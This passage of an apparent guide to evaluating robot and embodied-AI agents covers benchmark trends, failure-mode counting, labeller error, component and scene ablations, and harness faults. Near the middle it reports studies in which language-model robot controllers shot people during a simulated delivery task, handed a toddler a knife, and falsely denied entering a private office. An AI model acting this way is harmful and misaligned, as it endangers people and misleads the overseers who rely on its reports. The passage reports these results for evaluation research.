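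On the five benchmarks that Playground has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year and then to 43% in three months. This is Playground's best evidence of acceleration, because the set of benchmarks is fixed and the measure doesn't depend on π0. However, the threshold exaggerates smooth change, since a task that goes from 78% to 82% counts as much as one that goes from 0% to 100%.

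On RoboDojo's physical robots, the top language model completes only about a tenth of the hardest tasks. Each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model fees. Those figures evidently include failed attempts. At one success in ten, a single attempt would take about three minutes and cost about $11.50.

### What else could bend the curve

Most of the recent rise happened in little more than a week. Two releases eight days apart, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, raised the top rating by 281 points, which multiplies the odds by five. Playground reports that the odds grew just over ninefold in the whole three months, so they somewhat less than doubled in the roughly eleven weeks before those releases. That is still faster than the two-year trend, but far slower than a doubling every five weeks. The line also plots the best policy to date, so it can never fall, and the highest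 of many noisy ratings tends to be inflated by luck. Nine of the top ten policies were released in the same three months, which made a lucky high rating more likely than before, though luck alone is unlikely to produce 281 points.

Part of the gain may come from better harnesses. GPT-6 Astra averaged 29.0 on RoboDojo in Zhang and colleagues' harness and 38.0 in Wang and colleagues' best one, though on a shorter set of episodes. If evaluators run only the newest models in the newest harness, a plot of scores against release dates makes harness improvements look like model improvements. Rerunning an old model in the new harness would separate the two effects.

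The rules of the test matter in the same way. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which each model practises five episodes of a task, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempts ten new scenes. AMP1's score on RoboDojo more than tripled after practice, so results with and without practice shouldn't be plotted on the same trend line.

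Playground's explanation is that laboratories have begun to train their language models for robot use. Across 21 language models in the index, those with better coding benchmark scores usually have better robot ratings (a rank correlation of 0.81), which makes sense because the models control robots by writing code. GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, and Claude Fable 5.2's is 190 points higher. Other new models, such as Gemini 4 Carbon, are close to their predicted ratings. Playground acknowledges that public results can't establish where the extra skill comes from.

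If the laboratories did train for robots, the curve would look the same whether they trained for robot control in general or for the kinds of task in public benchmarks. Hidden layouts like RoboDojo's reveal whether a model is tuned to particular arrangements of objects, but not whether it has practised the published tasks in thousands of other arrangements. Tasks written after the model's training ended would be a stronger check.

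Benchmarks also become less useful as policies improve. A test that both policies nearly always pass adds little information to a rating, and measuring the remaining difference takes many trials. Distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 10% one takes about 20 trials per policy, while distinguishing 95% from 90% takes over 400. Paxton (2026) quotes Jason Ma, of the robotics company Dyna, calling evaluation "the bottleneck" because a good signal takes so long to get once models do fairly well.

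Benchmark maintainers retire easy tests and add hard ones, so a capability index has to compare models that never took the same test. The research group Epoch AI has this problem with its general index of AI capability. Its *Methodology* describes using item response theory, which can also place students who sat different exams on one scale. Epoch AI also plots the expected score on each benchmark against model capability. A steep curve means that the benchmark will soon saturate.

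The method works if one ability explains most results. Robot agents fit that assumption poorly because their profiles can be as uneven as Astra's. If the index adds a benchmark with written task descriptions, which suit language models, their ratings can rise although no policy has changed. Missing results make this worse. itcanthink observes that robotics has many benchmarks but few leaderboards that keep evolving, and some only ever include the policies that the designers chose for the original paper. GPT-6.2 Sol's rating comes from a single robot benchmark. Recomputing the trend on a fixed set of benchmarks that every plotted policy has taken, as Playground partly does with its five, would guard against these problems.

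Extrapolation is the weakest step. Playground projects that if the pace since September lasts another year, the top model will finish about nine in ten of the hardest RoboDojo tasks, taking about three minutes and $12 for each. At the two-year pace, it would finish about a quarter. Ten doublings in a year would multiply the leader's odds against π0 more than a thousandfold, to over 100,000 to 1. No direct test could confirm those odds, because π0 would win only about one comparison in 100,000.

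Slow forecasts have failed too. Roboticist Benjie Holson posted 15 household challenges for humanoid robots, such as opening a door with a round knob and hanging up a buttoned shirt, and expected them to take years. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months. Three months of data can't rule out either of Playground's projections, but the projections will diverge quickly. By the start of March 2027, the leader's odds against π0 would be about 700 to 1 at the five-week pace and about 160 to 1 at the five-month pace.

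## Failure modes: naming and counting what went wrong

A difficulty curve helps an engineer decide which videos to watch. To learn anything general from those videos, the engineer needs names for the failures and a consistent way to count them.

### Modes, symptoms and causes

A failure mode is a recurring, observable way in which episodes go wrong. Suppose a robot has to put a cup in the sink, and in 12 of its 40 failed episodes it closes the gripper beside the cup and lifts nothing. "Closes the gripper on nothing" is a failure mode because it recurs and is visible on video.

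A symptom is a sign that one episode went wrong, such as a cup lying on the floor at the end. Several failure modes can leave a cup there. It may have slipped out of the gripper on the way to the sink, the robot's elbow may have knocked it off the counter, or the robot may have let go of it too early. An engineer who knows only where the cup ended up can't tell which of these to fix.

The cause of a failure is the part of the agent or the test that, if changed, would have made the episode succeed. A robot might grasp beside the cup because someone bumped a camera, or because its demonstrations never included a cup that shape. These failures look the same on video, so an evaluator who writes "perception error" next to an episode is usually guessing. Confirming a cause takes an experiment, such as replacing one component and running the episode again.

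A low sub-score shows that an agent does badly at a type of task, but not how it fails. An agent with 12 points on Precision tasks, for example, could be jamming tubes against the rim of the rack or never picking one up.

### What a set of categories needs

The criteria have to be observable. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recall three of them watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The ice went in, but the robot wavered for a few seconds with the cup above the table, put it down and tipped it over. Two of them counted the episode as a failure and one as a success. They recommend writing the criteria beforehand in enough detail to settle such cases, for example by requiring that the cup end up back on the table without tipping over. They also recommend that the designer of the behaviour write the criteria and someone else do the grading, to expose gaps in the wording.

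Failure categories need precise definitions. If a robot lifts a cup and drops it two seconds later, that may or may not count as a "bad grasp". Two narrower categories, "gripper closes with nothing between the fingers" and "object leaves the gripper before the robot opens it", make it clear that the drop belongs in the second.

The categories also have to cover every failed episode. A category called "other" guarantees this, but if a third of the failures land in it, the list is missing a common failure mode. Evaluators also need a category for faults in the test, since Bagherieh and colleagues attributed most of AMP1's failures on RoboLab-120 to the benchmark. Another should cover episodes in which the robot ran out of time without making a visible mistake.

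The last requirement is a rule for episodes with several errors. Imagine a robot that closes its gripper on nothing, tries again, lifts the cup, drops it on the floor and spends the rest of the episode reaching for it in vain. An evaluator could record:

- **The first error:** the empty grasp. Every failure then gets one label, so the counts add up to the number of failures, but errors later in the episode disappear.
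- **All errors:** the empty grasp, the drop and the timeout. This shows how common each mistake is, but one slip can produce several entries, and the counts add up to more than the number of failures.
- **The first error the robot never recovered from:** the drop. This is usually the most informative single label, though someone has to judge what counts as a recovery.

Any of these is defensible. Two teams that follow different rules, however, can report very different counts from the same videos.

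### Automatic error types

In simulation, software can assign the labels. Li and colleagues did this in 2024 when they tested language models, among them GPT-4o and o1-preview, which are now old, on four separate jobs. While the model did one job, reference data or conventional software supplied the rest. The scoring differed from job to job:

- **Goal interpretation:** Software compares the model's formal list of conditions with a reference.
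- **Subgoal decomposition:** A search program finds actions that connect the model's subgoals, and a simulator runs the actions.
- **Action sequencing:** The simulator runs the model's actions directly.
- **Transition modeling:** The model writes down what each action requires and what it changes. Soaking a rag, for instance, requires holding the rag next to a sink with the tap on. Software compares these definitions with ones that experts wrote and checks whether a planning program can use them to reach the goal.

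Because the model starts each job from correct inputs, a misread instruction can't cause errors in its action plan. The tasks came from two household simulators, with 338 instructions from VirtualHome (8.8 steps on average) and 100 from BEHAVIOR (14.6 steps). The models received text descriptions of the scene instead of images and did not control motors.

In goal interpretation, models make two types of error: they leave out correct conditions or add wrong ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 69.6% of the correct conditions in VirtualHome, but only 21.7% of the conditions it listed were correct. Some mistakes were common to every model. For example, when asked to serve a meal, all of them put the chicken on the table, while the reference put it on a plate.

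For the two planning jobs, the software sorts errors into seven types:

| Error type | What the software detects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The plan isn't in the required format | An illegal symbol |
| Hallucination | The plan uses an object or action that doesn't exist | "Pour", in a setting without that action |
| Argument number | An action has too many or too few objects | "Put the cup", with no destination |
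| Missing step | Something the action requires has never been true | Taking food from a closed fridge |
| Wrong order | Something the action requires was true earlier but no longer is | Walking off after sitting down |
| Affordance | The object doesn't allow the action | Opening a spoon |
| Additional step | The action would achieve something already achieved | Opening a box twice |

In their introduction, Li and colleagues report that trajectory feasibility errors, which make a plan impossible to carry out, are common, at 45.2%. They put missing steps at 19.5% and additional steps at 14.2%, but they don't state what these are percentages of. About 20 plans in 100 lacked a step if all three figures are shares of all plans, but about 9 in 100 did if the 19.5% is a share of the infeasible plans.

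Their detailed results point to the first reading. Averaged over the 18 models, both simulators and both planning jobs, 41% of plans were infeasible, which is close to 45.2%, although the exact figure must come from some other mix. The breakdown for single models is clearer. These are the outcomes of action sequencing on the 100 BEHAVIOR tasks:

| Outcome | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
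|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 60 | 47 | 34 |
| Ran to the end but missed the goal | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Missing step | 25 | 36 | 38 |
| Wrong order | 5 | 9 | 15 |
| Affordance | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Hallucination | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each column adds up to 100, so the error figures are shares of all plans, and each infeasible plan has one label. In effect, the label records the plan's first error, which makes sense because a simulator can't continue past an impossible action.

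The software counts additional steps on top of the other outcomes, so they don't fit in the table. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote subgoals for VirtualHome, 92.0% of its plans were feasible and 24.6% had an additional step, so at least 16.6% were in both groups. Since 89.1% of the plans reached the goal, at least 13.7% did so despite an additional step. The most frequent error for the strongest models on that task was therefore often harmless, at least in a simulator where opening a box twice has no consequences.

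The counts also depend on how strict the simulator is. In the same subgoal test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet left out a step in 2.7% of its VirtualHome plans and 44% of its BEHAVIOR plans. BEHAVIOR's tasks are longer, but Li and colleagues also point out that it requires an agent to hold a cleaning tool to wash something, while VirtualHome doesn't. Because the same omission can count as an error in only one of the simulators, these figures are better for comparing models within a simulator than across the two.

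The seven types of planning error don't cover failures in carrying out the plan, such as when a robot correctly plans to open the fridge but can't grip the handle. Later work also counts movement errors, such as the empty grasps and failed placements counted by Wang and colleagues.

### Shares and rates

Percentages of failures and percentages of episodes answer different questions, and confusing them can reverse a comparison. Two invented agents each attempt 100 episodes:

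| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failed episodes | 50 | 10 |
| Failures from a bad grasp | 25 | 8 |
| Bad grasps as a share of failures | 50% | 80% |
| Bad grasps as a rate per episode | 25% | 8% |

B is about a third as likely as A to fail because of a bad grasp, but bad grasps make up most of B's failures because it has eliminated most of its other failures. A pie chart of each agent's failures would therefore make B look worse at grasping than A.

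The share is the right figure for deciding what B's developers should fix next. Comparing the two agents, or predicting how often a robot will drop things in a kitchen, requires the rate. The rate is also the most that a fix can add to an agent's success rate. Eliminating bad grasps would raise A's success rate from 50% to at most 75%, and B's from 90% to at most 98%. The gains could be smaller, because an episode that gets past the grasp can still fail later.

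The models that Li and colleagues tested show the same reversal. Missing steps account for a larger share of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures (25 of 40, or 63%) than of Llama 3 70B's (38 of 66, or 58%), but Claude leaves out a step in 25% of its plans, compared with 38% for Llama.

Sometimes neither figure is enough, because an agent can only make a mistake at a step it reaches. Suppose that in 20 of A's failures the robot went to the wrong counter and never reached for anything. Its 25 bad grasps then came from 80 episodes, a rate of 31%. If the developers fixed the navigation, bad grasps would probably rise to about 31 in 100 episodes, and a report that gave only the rate per episode would make it look as if grasping had got worse.

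Retries cause a similar problem when evaluators count events instead of episodes. A robot that closes its gripper on nothing four times and then succeeds adds four empty grasps to the count, while a robot that gives up after the first adds one.

### Counting on physical robots

Identifying a physical robot's failures usually requires a person to watch it. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that every evaluation describe its common and surprising failures, with categories, frequencies and pictures or videos. They expect these descriptions to show what to guard against when building a policy into a larger system. The descriptions also give later researchers a baseline, since a change in the type or frequency of failures is a form of progress.

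Kress-Gazit and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that has to push a bowl of artificial fruit to a particular area of a table. They trained six policies on the same demonstrations, with different network designs, inputs and settings. A common failure was to miss the bowl on the approach. Policy 5 did this nine times, while policies 1, 2 and 3 never did. The demonstrations can't explain this difference, since they were identical. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest that such patterns can guide further tests and design decisions.

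The nine misses also have to be compared with the number of runs. The paper gives run counts for only three bowl policies (28, 18 and 19) and doesn't match them to the numbered policies. Nine misses would be half of 18 runs but only about a third of 28. A policy with zero recorded misses may still miss sometimes, since one that misses one time in ten has a 15% chance of completing 18 runs without a miss (0.9^18).

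Evaluators can also record how far each run got. For their pancake task, Kress-Gazit and colleagues give these counts of runs that completed each stage:

| Stage | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 18 | 17 | 23 |
| Both spatulas picked up | 18 | 17 | 23 |
| Pancake flipped | 18 | 16 | 23 |
| Pancake lifted | 15 | 12 | 5 |
| Task completed | 15 | 11 | 4 |

Dividing each count by the one above it gives the chance of completing a stage once the robot has reached it, assuming no run skipped a stage. For the lift, that is 83% for A, 75% for B and 22% for C. Each stage's share of failures is misleading here too. All three of A's failures and 18 of C's 19 happened at the lift, but A is much better at lifting than C.

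Stage counts use the same information as partial credit but keep the stages separate. However, they don't show what went wrong within a stage. A run stops at the lift whether the spatula slides over the pancake or pushes it off the griddle, and a developer would want to know which happened. A useful record therefore needs both the stage and the failure mode.

### Failures that the success rule misses

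The counts so far cover only failed episodes. An episode can also go badly while meeting the success rule, because most rules depend only on the final state.

The mildest case is a detour. One of the bowl policies finished the task in 4 seconds on one run but took 15 on another because the arm moved back and forth above the bowl before touching it. Both runs count as successes. Kress-Gazit and colleagues did not count collisions with other objects as failures in the energy-bar test. In the pancake test, the evaluator answered a separate question about collisions and reported them in 2 of policy B's 17 runs and in none of the other policies' runs.

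Software can check for side effects if someone can express them as a rule about sensor readings. Kress-Gazit and colleagues use signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about measurements over time. They wanted the arm to stay clear of the table while pushing the bowl, so they wrote a rule that must hold at every moment:

if contact > 100, then height > 0.25

Contact is a sensor reading of about 20 when the robot isn't touching anything and over 500 when it is. Height is the position of the robot's hand above the table. The method also measures how close a run came to breaking the rule. At each moment the score is

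max(100 − contact, height − 0.25)

and the run's score is the lowest value it reaches. A run in which the hand touches the bowl and sinks to 0.24 scores −0.01, which is a narrow violation. A run in which the robot never touches the bowl scores about 80, because 100 − 20 = 80.

Policy 1, which never missed the bowl, broke the table rule most often. Policy 5 got the most scores near 80 because it often failed to touch anything. Averaging these scores would be a mistake because it would reward policy 5 for missing. A robot that does nothing causes no side effects, so evaluators should count side effects only over the runs where the robot could have caused them.

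A benchmark can also include side effects in its success rule. In the humanoid benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a robot making pour-over coffee must get at least 150 millilitres of water through the dripper and spill no more than 5%. When it waters plants, it may spill up to 20%. This stops a flooded counter from counting as a success, but a robot that neatly pours 140 millilitres fails just as one that floods the counter does. Publishing the amount spilled as well would distinguish the two failures.

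Designers can only write rules for harms they think of. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) put language models in control of a simulated delivery robot whose tools included a gun. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance in one scenario, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then carried on with the delivery. A rule that checked only whether the package arrived would not have recorded the shootings. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone in these tests.

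*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the hypotheticals but did much worse when controlling the robot, often because they misunderstood their surroundings. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

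The comparison between text and robot is the most useful result, because it shows that a model's written answers can be a poor guide to what it does when it controls a robot. Bhamidipaty and colleagues built the scenarios to bring out failures, so the counts are not everyday rates. The 30% applies to one scenario. If a situation like it arose once in 10,000 household chores (an invented figure), the failure would occur in about three of every 100,000 chores. Nobody has measured how often such situations arise.

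In the same study, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had. Embodied benchmarks rarely test for such false reports. Even the three in the survey by Chen and colleagues that test whether an agent checks the outcome could miss them, because an agent could pass such a test and still misreport what it found.

An evaluator can easily check an agent's self-reports by asking it at the end of each episode whether it finished the task and comparing the answer with the simulator's record. Two agents that each fail 40 episodes in 100 have the same success rate, but if one admits every failure and the other reports success in 30 of them, the second is much harder to use because its owner has to check everything it does. Distinguishing an honest mistake from a denial like Fable 5.1's also requires evidence about what the model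 believed.

### Whether the labels can be trusted

A count of failure modes is only as good as the labels behind it. When people assign them, the usual check is to have two raters label the same episodes independently and see how often they agree. Raw agreement can look better than it is, because raters who both favour a common label will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

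kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters each label 100 failed episodes and each calls 80 of them bad grasps. They would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree on 84 episodes, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues don't report a figure of this kind for their own labels, although their disagreement over the ice shows why one would help. They recommend that evaluators not know which policy they are watching, which protects against favouritism but not against vague categories.

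Raters can also agree on what happened but disagree about whether it was a failure. In another scenario that Kezin and colleagues tested, a man was beating a warehouse worker, and Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. Some raters might call that a catastrophic failure and others a defence of the worker. If a report records the event as "shot a person" and describes the circumstances, readers can judge for themselves. Labels about a model's state of mind, such as "suspected that it had entered the office", are even harder to agree on, because raters have to infer them from evidence such as the model's written reasoning.

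Language models can label far more video than people can. In 2024, Kress-Gazit and colleagues considered automatic labelling promising but not yet reliable for physical robots. Models have become much better at interpreting video since then, but even a good labeller can distort a comparison. Suppose a model catches 90% of bad grasps and wrongly reports one in 10% of the other episodes. Applied to the invented agents A and B, it would give:

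| | True rate | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 25% | 22.5% | 7.5% | 30.0% |
| Agent B | 8% | 7.2% | 9.2% | 16.4% |

Agent A makes bad grasps about three times as often as Agent B, but by the reported rates it makes them less than twice as often. More than half of B's reported bad grasps are false alarms. False alarms inflate the failure rates of the best agents most, because those agents have the most episodes in which nothing went wrong.

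If evaluators know the labeller's error rates, they can undo the distortion:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For B, that gives (16.4 − 10) / (90 − 10), which is 8%. To estimate the error rates, people have to label a sample of the same episodes, including successful ones, or they will miss many of the false alarms. They should sample each agent separately, because a labeller that is accurate on a slow arm may miss slips by a fast one, and a single correction for both would then favour the fast arm.

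## Finding the cause of a failure

A count of failure modes shows which failures are most common but not what to repair, because a label such as "dropped the cup" describes what happened but not why. An engineer can confirm the cause only by experiment, changing one thing, keeping everything else the same and checking whether the outcome changes.

Even that can mislead. Suppose a robot has to fetch the red cup but mistakes a blue cup for it, and its grip is also too weak to hold either one:

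| | Weak grip | Repaired grip |
|---|---|---|
| Confuses the cups | Drops the blue cup | Delivers the blue cup |
| Recognises the red cup | Drops the red cup | Delivers the red cup |

The episode has two causes, perception and grip, and it still fails if an engineer repairs only one of them. Changing one thing at a time will therefore find neither cause, and an engineer who repairs only perception may wrongly conclude that perception was fine.

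Wang and colleagues found a case like this in RoboDojo's mahjong task, make_kong. One arm can't both turn the tile to the required angle and place it, but GPT-6 Astra never passed the tile to the other arm. When they showed Astra 16 pictures from a successful attempt, it copied the handover, then knocked over the row of tiles on the last push. The original plan was at fault, but improving it did not raise the score above 0.

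Fixing two faults together can raise a success rate by more than the sum of the gains from fixing each alone. Suppose a robot recognises the right cup in 60% of episodes and, independently, keeps hold of what it picks up in 50%. It succeeds in 30% of episodes (0.6 × 0.5). Perfect perception would raise success by 20 points, to 50%, and a perfect grip would raise it by 30 points, to 60%. Fixing both would raise it by 70 points, 20 more than the separate gains combined, because 20% of episodes have both faults and succeed only if both are fixed. A reviewer who labels each failure by its first error would attribute failure to perception in 40% of episodes, although fixing perception alone would raise success by only 20 points.

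Some failures have two possible repairs, either of which would be enough. If a motion planner swings the arm wildly and knocks over a vase, either a better planner or a rule that stops the arm every second for a new observation would have saved the vase. Whether the planner or the missing rule counts as the cause depends on what the engineer can change.

An agent that succeeds on half of its attempts at a layout will often succeed on the next attempt without any repair, so one success after a repair doesn't prove that the repair fixed the cause of the failure. The engineer needs to compare several attempts with the repair to several without it.

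### Swapping a component

When an agent consists of separate modules, the most direct experiment is to replace one of them. Li and colleagues did something similar when they gave language models correct inputs for each planning job. Lim and colleagues built PRISM so that researchers can do it while an agent carries out whole chores. Its tasks take place in five simulated apartments of four to eight rooms, and its reference agent repeats three steps, up to 60 times per task:

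1. A perception module lists the objects in view.
2. A memory module, which is a language model, summarises progress so far and names the room to visit next.
3. A planning module, also a language model, picks one of 21 actions, such as opening a door. Software limits it to visible objects that suit the action.

In the main experiments, which covered seven models, the simulator gave the agent a list of the objects in view, so faulty perception can't explain any of the failures. GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, completed 91.7% of the tasks given as explicit instructions (the Basic tier), 72.2% of those given as vague remarks (Reasoning) and 80.0% of the long chores (Long-horizon).

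The small model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed 66.7%, 70.0% and 20.0%. Lim and colleagues attribute its drop on long tasks to the episode's text growing until later instructions are lost. That is hard to reconcile with their design, in which the memory module reads only the last ten steps. They ran the swaps only on GPT-5.2, so they have not tested this explanation on Flash Lite.

PRISM's room labels have the same limitation. The models succeeded on 86.1% of Basic tasks set in one room and 67.2% of those that crossed rooms. On Long-horizon tasks the rates were 68.1% and 58.2%. But the tasks that cross rooms may also be longer or involve more awkward objects. To show that changing rooms causes the failures, an evaluator would have to run the same chore twice, once across rooms and once with all the objects moved into one room.

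The swaps come closer to that standard. Lim and colleagues changed one part of the GPT-5.2 agent at a time and reran it on a subset of 45 tasks, 15 from each tier:

| Change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (perfect perception) | 74.0% |
| Hide 20% of visible objects at random | 72.0% |
| Hide 40% of visible objects at random | 64.0% |
| Let a vision model name the objects | 62.0% |
| Remove the list of what each room contains | 60.0% |
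| Replace the progress summary with a raw log of actions | 62.0% |
| Remove the progress summary | 38.0% |
| Use Claude Sonnet 4.6 for memory | 70.0% |
| Use Claude Sonnet 4.6 for planning | 72.0% |
| Replace the agent with a person | 92.0% |

All of these rates are multiples of 2%, which fits 50 attempts but not 45, where 33 successes would be 73.3% and 34 would be 75.6%. If there were 50 attempts, hiding 40% of the objects reduced successes by five and using the vision model reduced them by six. The finding that the vision model did more harm than random omissions would then depend on a difference of one task.

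An agent can recover from a random omission by walking closer, but Lim and colleagues argue that a vision model's errors are systematic and tend to affect the objects the task depends on, such as the fridge when the agent has to fill a container. The simulator also supplied each object's exact identity once the vision model had named its type, so a complete vision system would probably do worse.

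Removing the progress summary lowered the score by 36 points, which shows that the agent relies heavily on it but not that poor summaries cause its remaining failures. Testing that would require giving the agent perfect summaries, which PRISM doesn't provide. Switching either module to Claude changed the result by only one or two tasks, so neither was obviously worse than its replacement. The person's score of 92.0% shows that most of the tasks GPT-5.2 failed were feasible.

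### Changing the scene

Researchers can change what a VLA sees, though it has no perception module to replace. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put mirrors into eight of RoboDojo's simulated tasks. They ran each policy on the same layouts under four conditions: no mirror, one upright mirror, two upright mirrors and a mirrored tabletop.

All five systems did worse with every arrangement of mirrors. The world action model VPP2 fell from 72.5% without a mirror to 33.3% with one, 35.0% with two and 27.5% on the mirrored tabletop. GPT-6 Astra dropped least, from 65.0% to 62.5%, 52.5% and 47.5% in the same three arrangements.

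An upright mirror does two things at once. It shows a second copy of the cups and blocks, and it stands in the way of the arm. To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues replaced the mirrors with matte panels of the same size in the same places and reran two policies, the VLA WALL-OSS and the world action model Awomo-0.5. They report how many of the 120 matched episodes failed only with mirrors or only with panels, and the success rates with panels follow from those counts:

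| Policy | Number of panels | Empty scene | Matte panels | Mirrors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | One | 67.5% | 25.8% | 21.7% |
| WALL-OSS | Two | 67.5% | 34.2% | 15.0% |
| Awomo-0.5 | One | 60.8% | 23.3% | 15.8% |
| Awomo-0.5 | Two | 60.8% | 39.2% | 6.7% |

With one mirror, most of the drop in performance came from the panel itself. A plain panel lowered WALL-OSS's score by 41.7 points, and the reflection lowered it by another 4.2. With two mirrors, the reflections mattered much more. They lowered Awomo-0.5's score by 32.5 points, compared with 21.7 for the panels.

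The panel's own effect may also be partly visual, since neither policy had learned to work beside a granite slab. Two panels did less harm than one, which suggests that a panel's position matters more than the number of panels.

Reflections also caused failures without any collision. Liu and colleagues looked at the layouts where the policy succeeded in the empty scene and touched neither the mirrors nor the matte panels. With two mirrors, Awomo-0.5 had 40 such cases. It failed only with the mirrors in 20 of them, and only with the panels in two. Contact alone is also a poor guide to the cause of a failure. Astra touched a mirror in 85% of its two-mirror episodes, more than any other system, but lost only 12.5 points.

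Their cleanest experiment uses a T-shaped block that touches a mirror, so the block and its reflection look like one larger shape. The robot has to move the block away from the glass. In one arrangement, VPP2 hit the mirror about 12 times per episode and moved the block less than a hundredth of a millimetre. A reviewer watching the video might well record the cause as "confused by the reflection".

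Liu and colleagues covered the join between the block and its reflection with a matte patch, but VPP2 still failed all five attempts. When they let the simulated arm pass through the mirror, VPP2 succeeded in all five. A second arrangement gave the same results. In both arrangements, the mirror blocking the arm was enough to explain the failure. VPP2 may still have misread the reflection, though, because a hand reaching for it could also end up behind the block.

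The mirrored tabletop doesn't obstruct the arm, since the surface stays in the same place. On three tasks, VPP2's success fell from 97.8% to 4.4%, and the share of episodes in which it closed the gripper on nothing and lifted rose from 0% to 95.6%. There was no control with a matte tabletop in an unfamiliar colour, so some of the drop could be a reaction to any new surface. Astra's success on the same tasks was 33.3% on both surfaces, but its episodes with an empty grasp rose from two to four out of 15. That is too few episodes to establish a difference, though an unchanged success rate can hide a change in how an agent fails.

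Mirrors also lowered π0.5's success rate on a physical arm, from 77.5% of 40 trials without a mirror to 52.5% beside an upright one and 27.5% on a mirrored tabletop. Liu and colleagues didn't test matte panels on the physical arm, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from reflection rather than obstruction.

### Changing the harness

When a language model controls the robot, researchers can keep the model fixed and change the software around it. Wang and colleagues did this with GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, starting from the official harness and keeping each change that seemed to help. They scored every version once on a reduced set of 111 episodes and counted empty grasps in 42 of those episodes.

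| Version | Total score | Precision score | Empty grasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official harness | 29.7 | 12.7 | Not counted |
| Keep every image from the episode | 34.7 | 9.4 | Not counted |
| Also stop each motion after 20 steps | 38.0 | 25.0 | 47 |
| Also report readings from the grippers | 39.8 | 19.7 | 41 |
| Also show estimated depth | 42.4 | 20.6 | 16 |
| Also allow code and lift the limit on decisions | 50.3 | 29.1 | 15 |

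The official harness kept only the images from the last two looks. Keeping all of them raised the total score, and the 20-step limit gave Astra a chance to correct a bad motion. After those two changes, the Precision score roughly doubled, matching DM0.5's 24.8.

Much of the model's apparent weakness therefore came from the harness. The size of the gain is less certain, because the 12.7 comes from the full benchmark and the 25.0 from about 20 episodes. The model's settings also mattered. With the same harness and 20-step limit, lowering Astra's reasoning effort from medium to low cut the Precision score to 5.3.

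Depth had the clearest effect on behaviour. Wang and colleagues gave Astra an extra image showing distances that a neural network had estimated from an ordinary picture. The estimates were off by tens of centimetres, but they put near and far surfaces in the right order. Empty grasps fell from 41 to 16, and failed attempts at fine placement fell from 18 to 7. With exact depth from the simulator, there were 17 empty grasps, so the drop is unlikely to be luck. Astra had evidently been missing information about where objects were. However, the same change also added camera positions and more gripper readings to the text, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of depth images.

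The total score would not have revealed this, because it rose by only 2.6 points, no more than the typical swing between runs. Depth information should affect the number of empty grasps more directly, and that count showed the effect more clearly.

Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol, the model that reviewed the videos, written definitions of what to count. For example, an empty grasp means that the gripper closes on an object but doesn't hold it. Each attempt counts once, and closing an empty hand to press something doesn't count. Another agent sent back any review whose counts didn't match the evidence. The counts exclude events that couldn't be confirmed from the frames, so they are minimums.

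The last change is the hardest to interpret because it combined two. Astra could now write code to work out positions from pixels, and it was no longer limited to 100 decisions per episode. The total rose by 7.9 points, mostly on Long-horizon and Memory tasks, which need many decisions. Removing the limit may have helped, because in an earlier test, allowing up to four moves per decision raised the total from 38.0 to 42.0, mostly from six episodes that had previously run out of decisions. Code probably helped too. On one layout of the tube task, Astra scored 40 with depth alone and 100 with code, and it used fewer decisions with code (57 against 65).

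Wang and colleagues describe their design as a path, not a full factorial. They tested each change on top of those they had already kept, so the table shows what depth adds to a harness with the full history, the 20-step limit and the gripper readings. It doesn't show what depth would add to the official harness, or whether the final version still needs depth now that Astra can calculate positions in code.

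Testing five changes in every combination would take 32 versions and 3,552 episodes, or nearly $18,000 at $5 an episode. Removing each change in turn from the final version would take 555 episodes, or about $7,000 at that version's higher price per episode, and would show which of the five still matter.

### When the test is at fault

The harness had a fault: it reported back the gripper opening Astra had asked for, whatever the fingers did. In one episode of the tube task, Astra asked for an opening of 0.24 and the fingers stopped at 0.44 with the tube between them. An agent that sees only its own command can't tell from the numbers whether it is holding anything. Giving Astra the measured gripper opening corrected the fault.

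The programs that judge success can make the same mistake. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, found it in many success checkers in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. One task is to put an object on a stand. In one test, the checker reported success as soon as the robot received the command to open its gripper, even though the gripper still held a computer mouse 21 centimetres above the stand.

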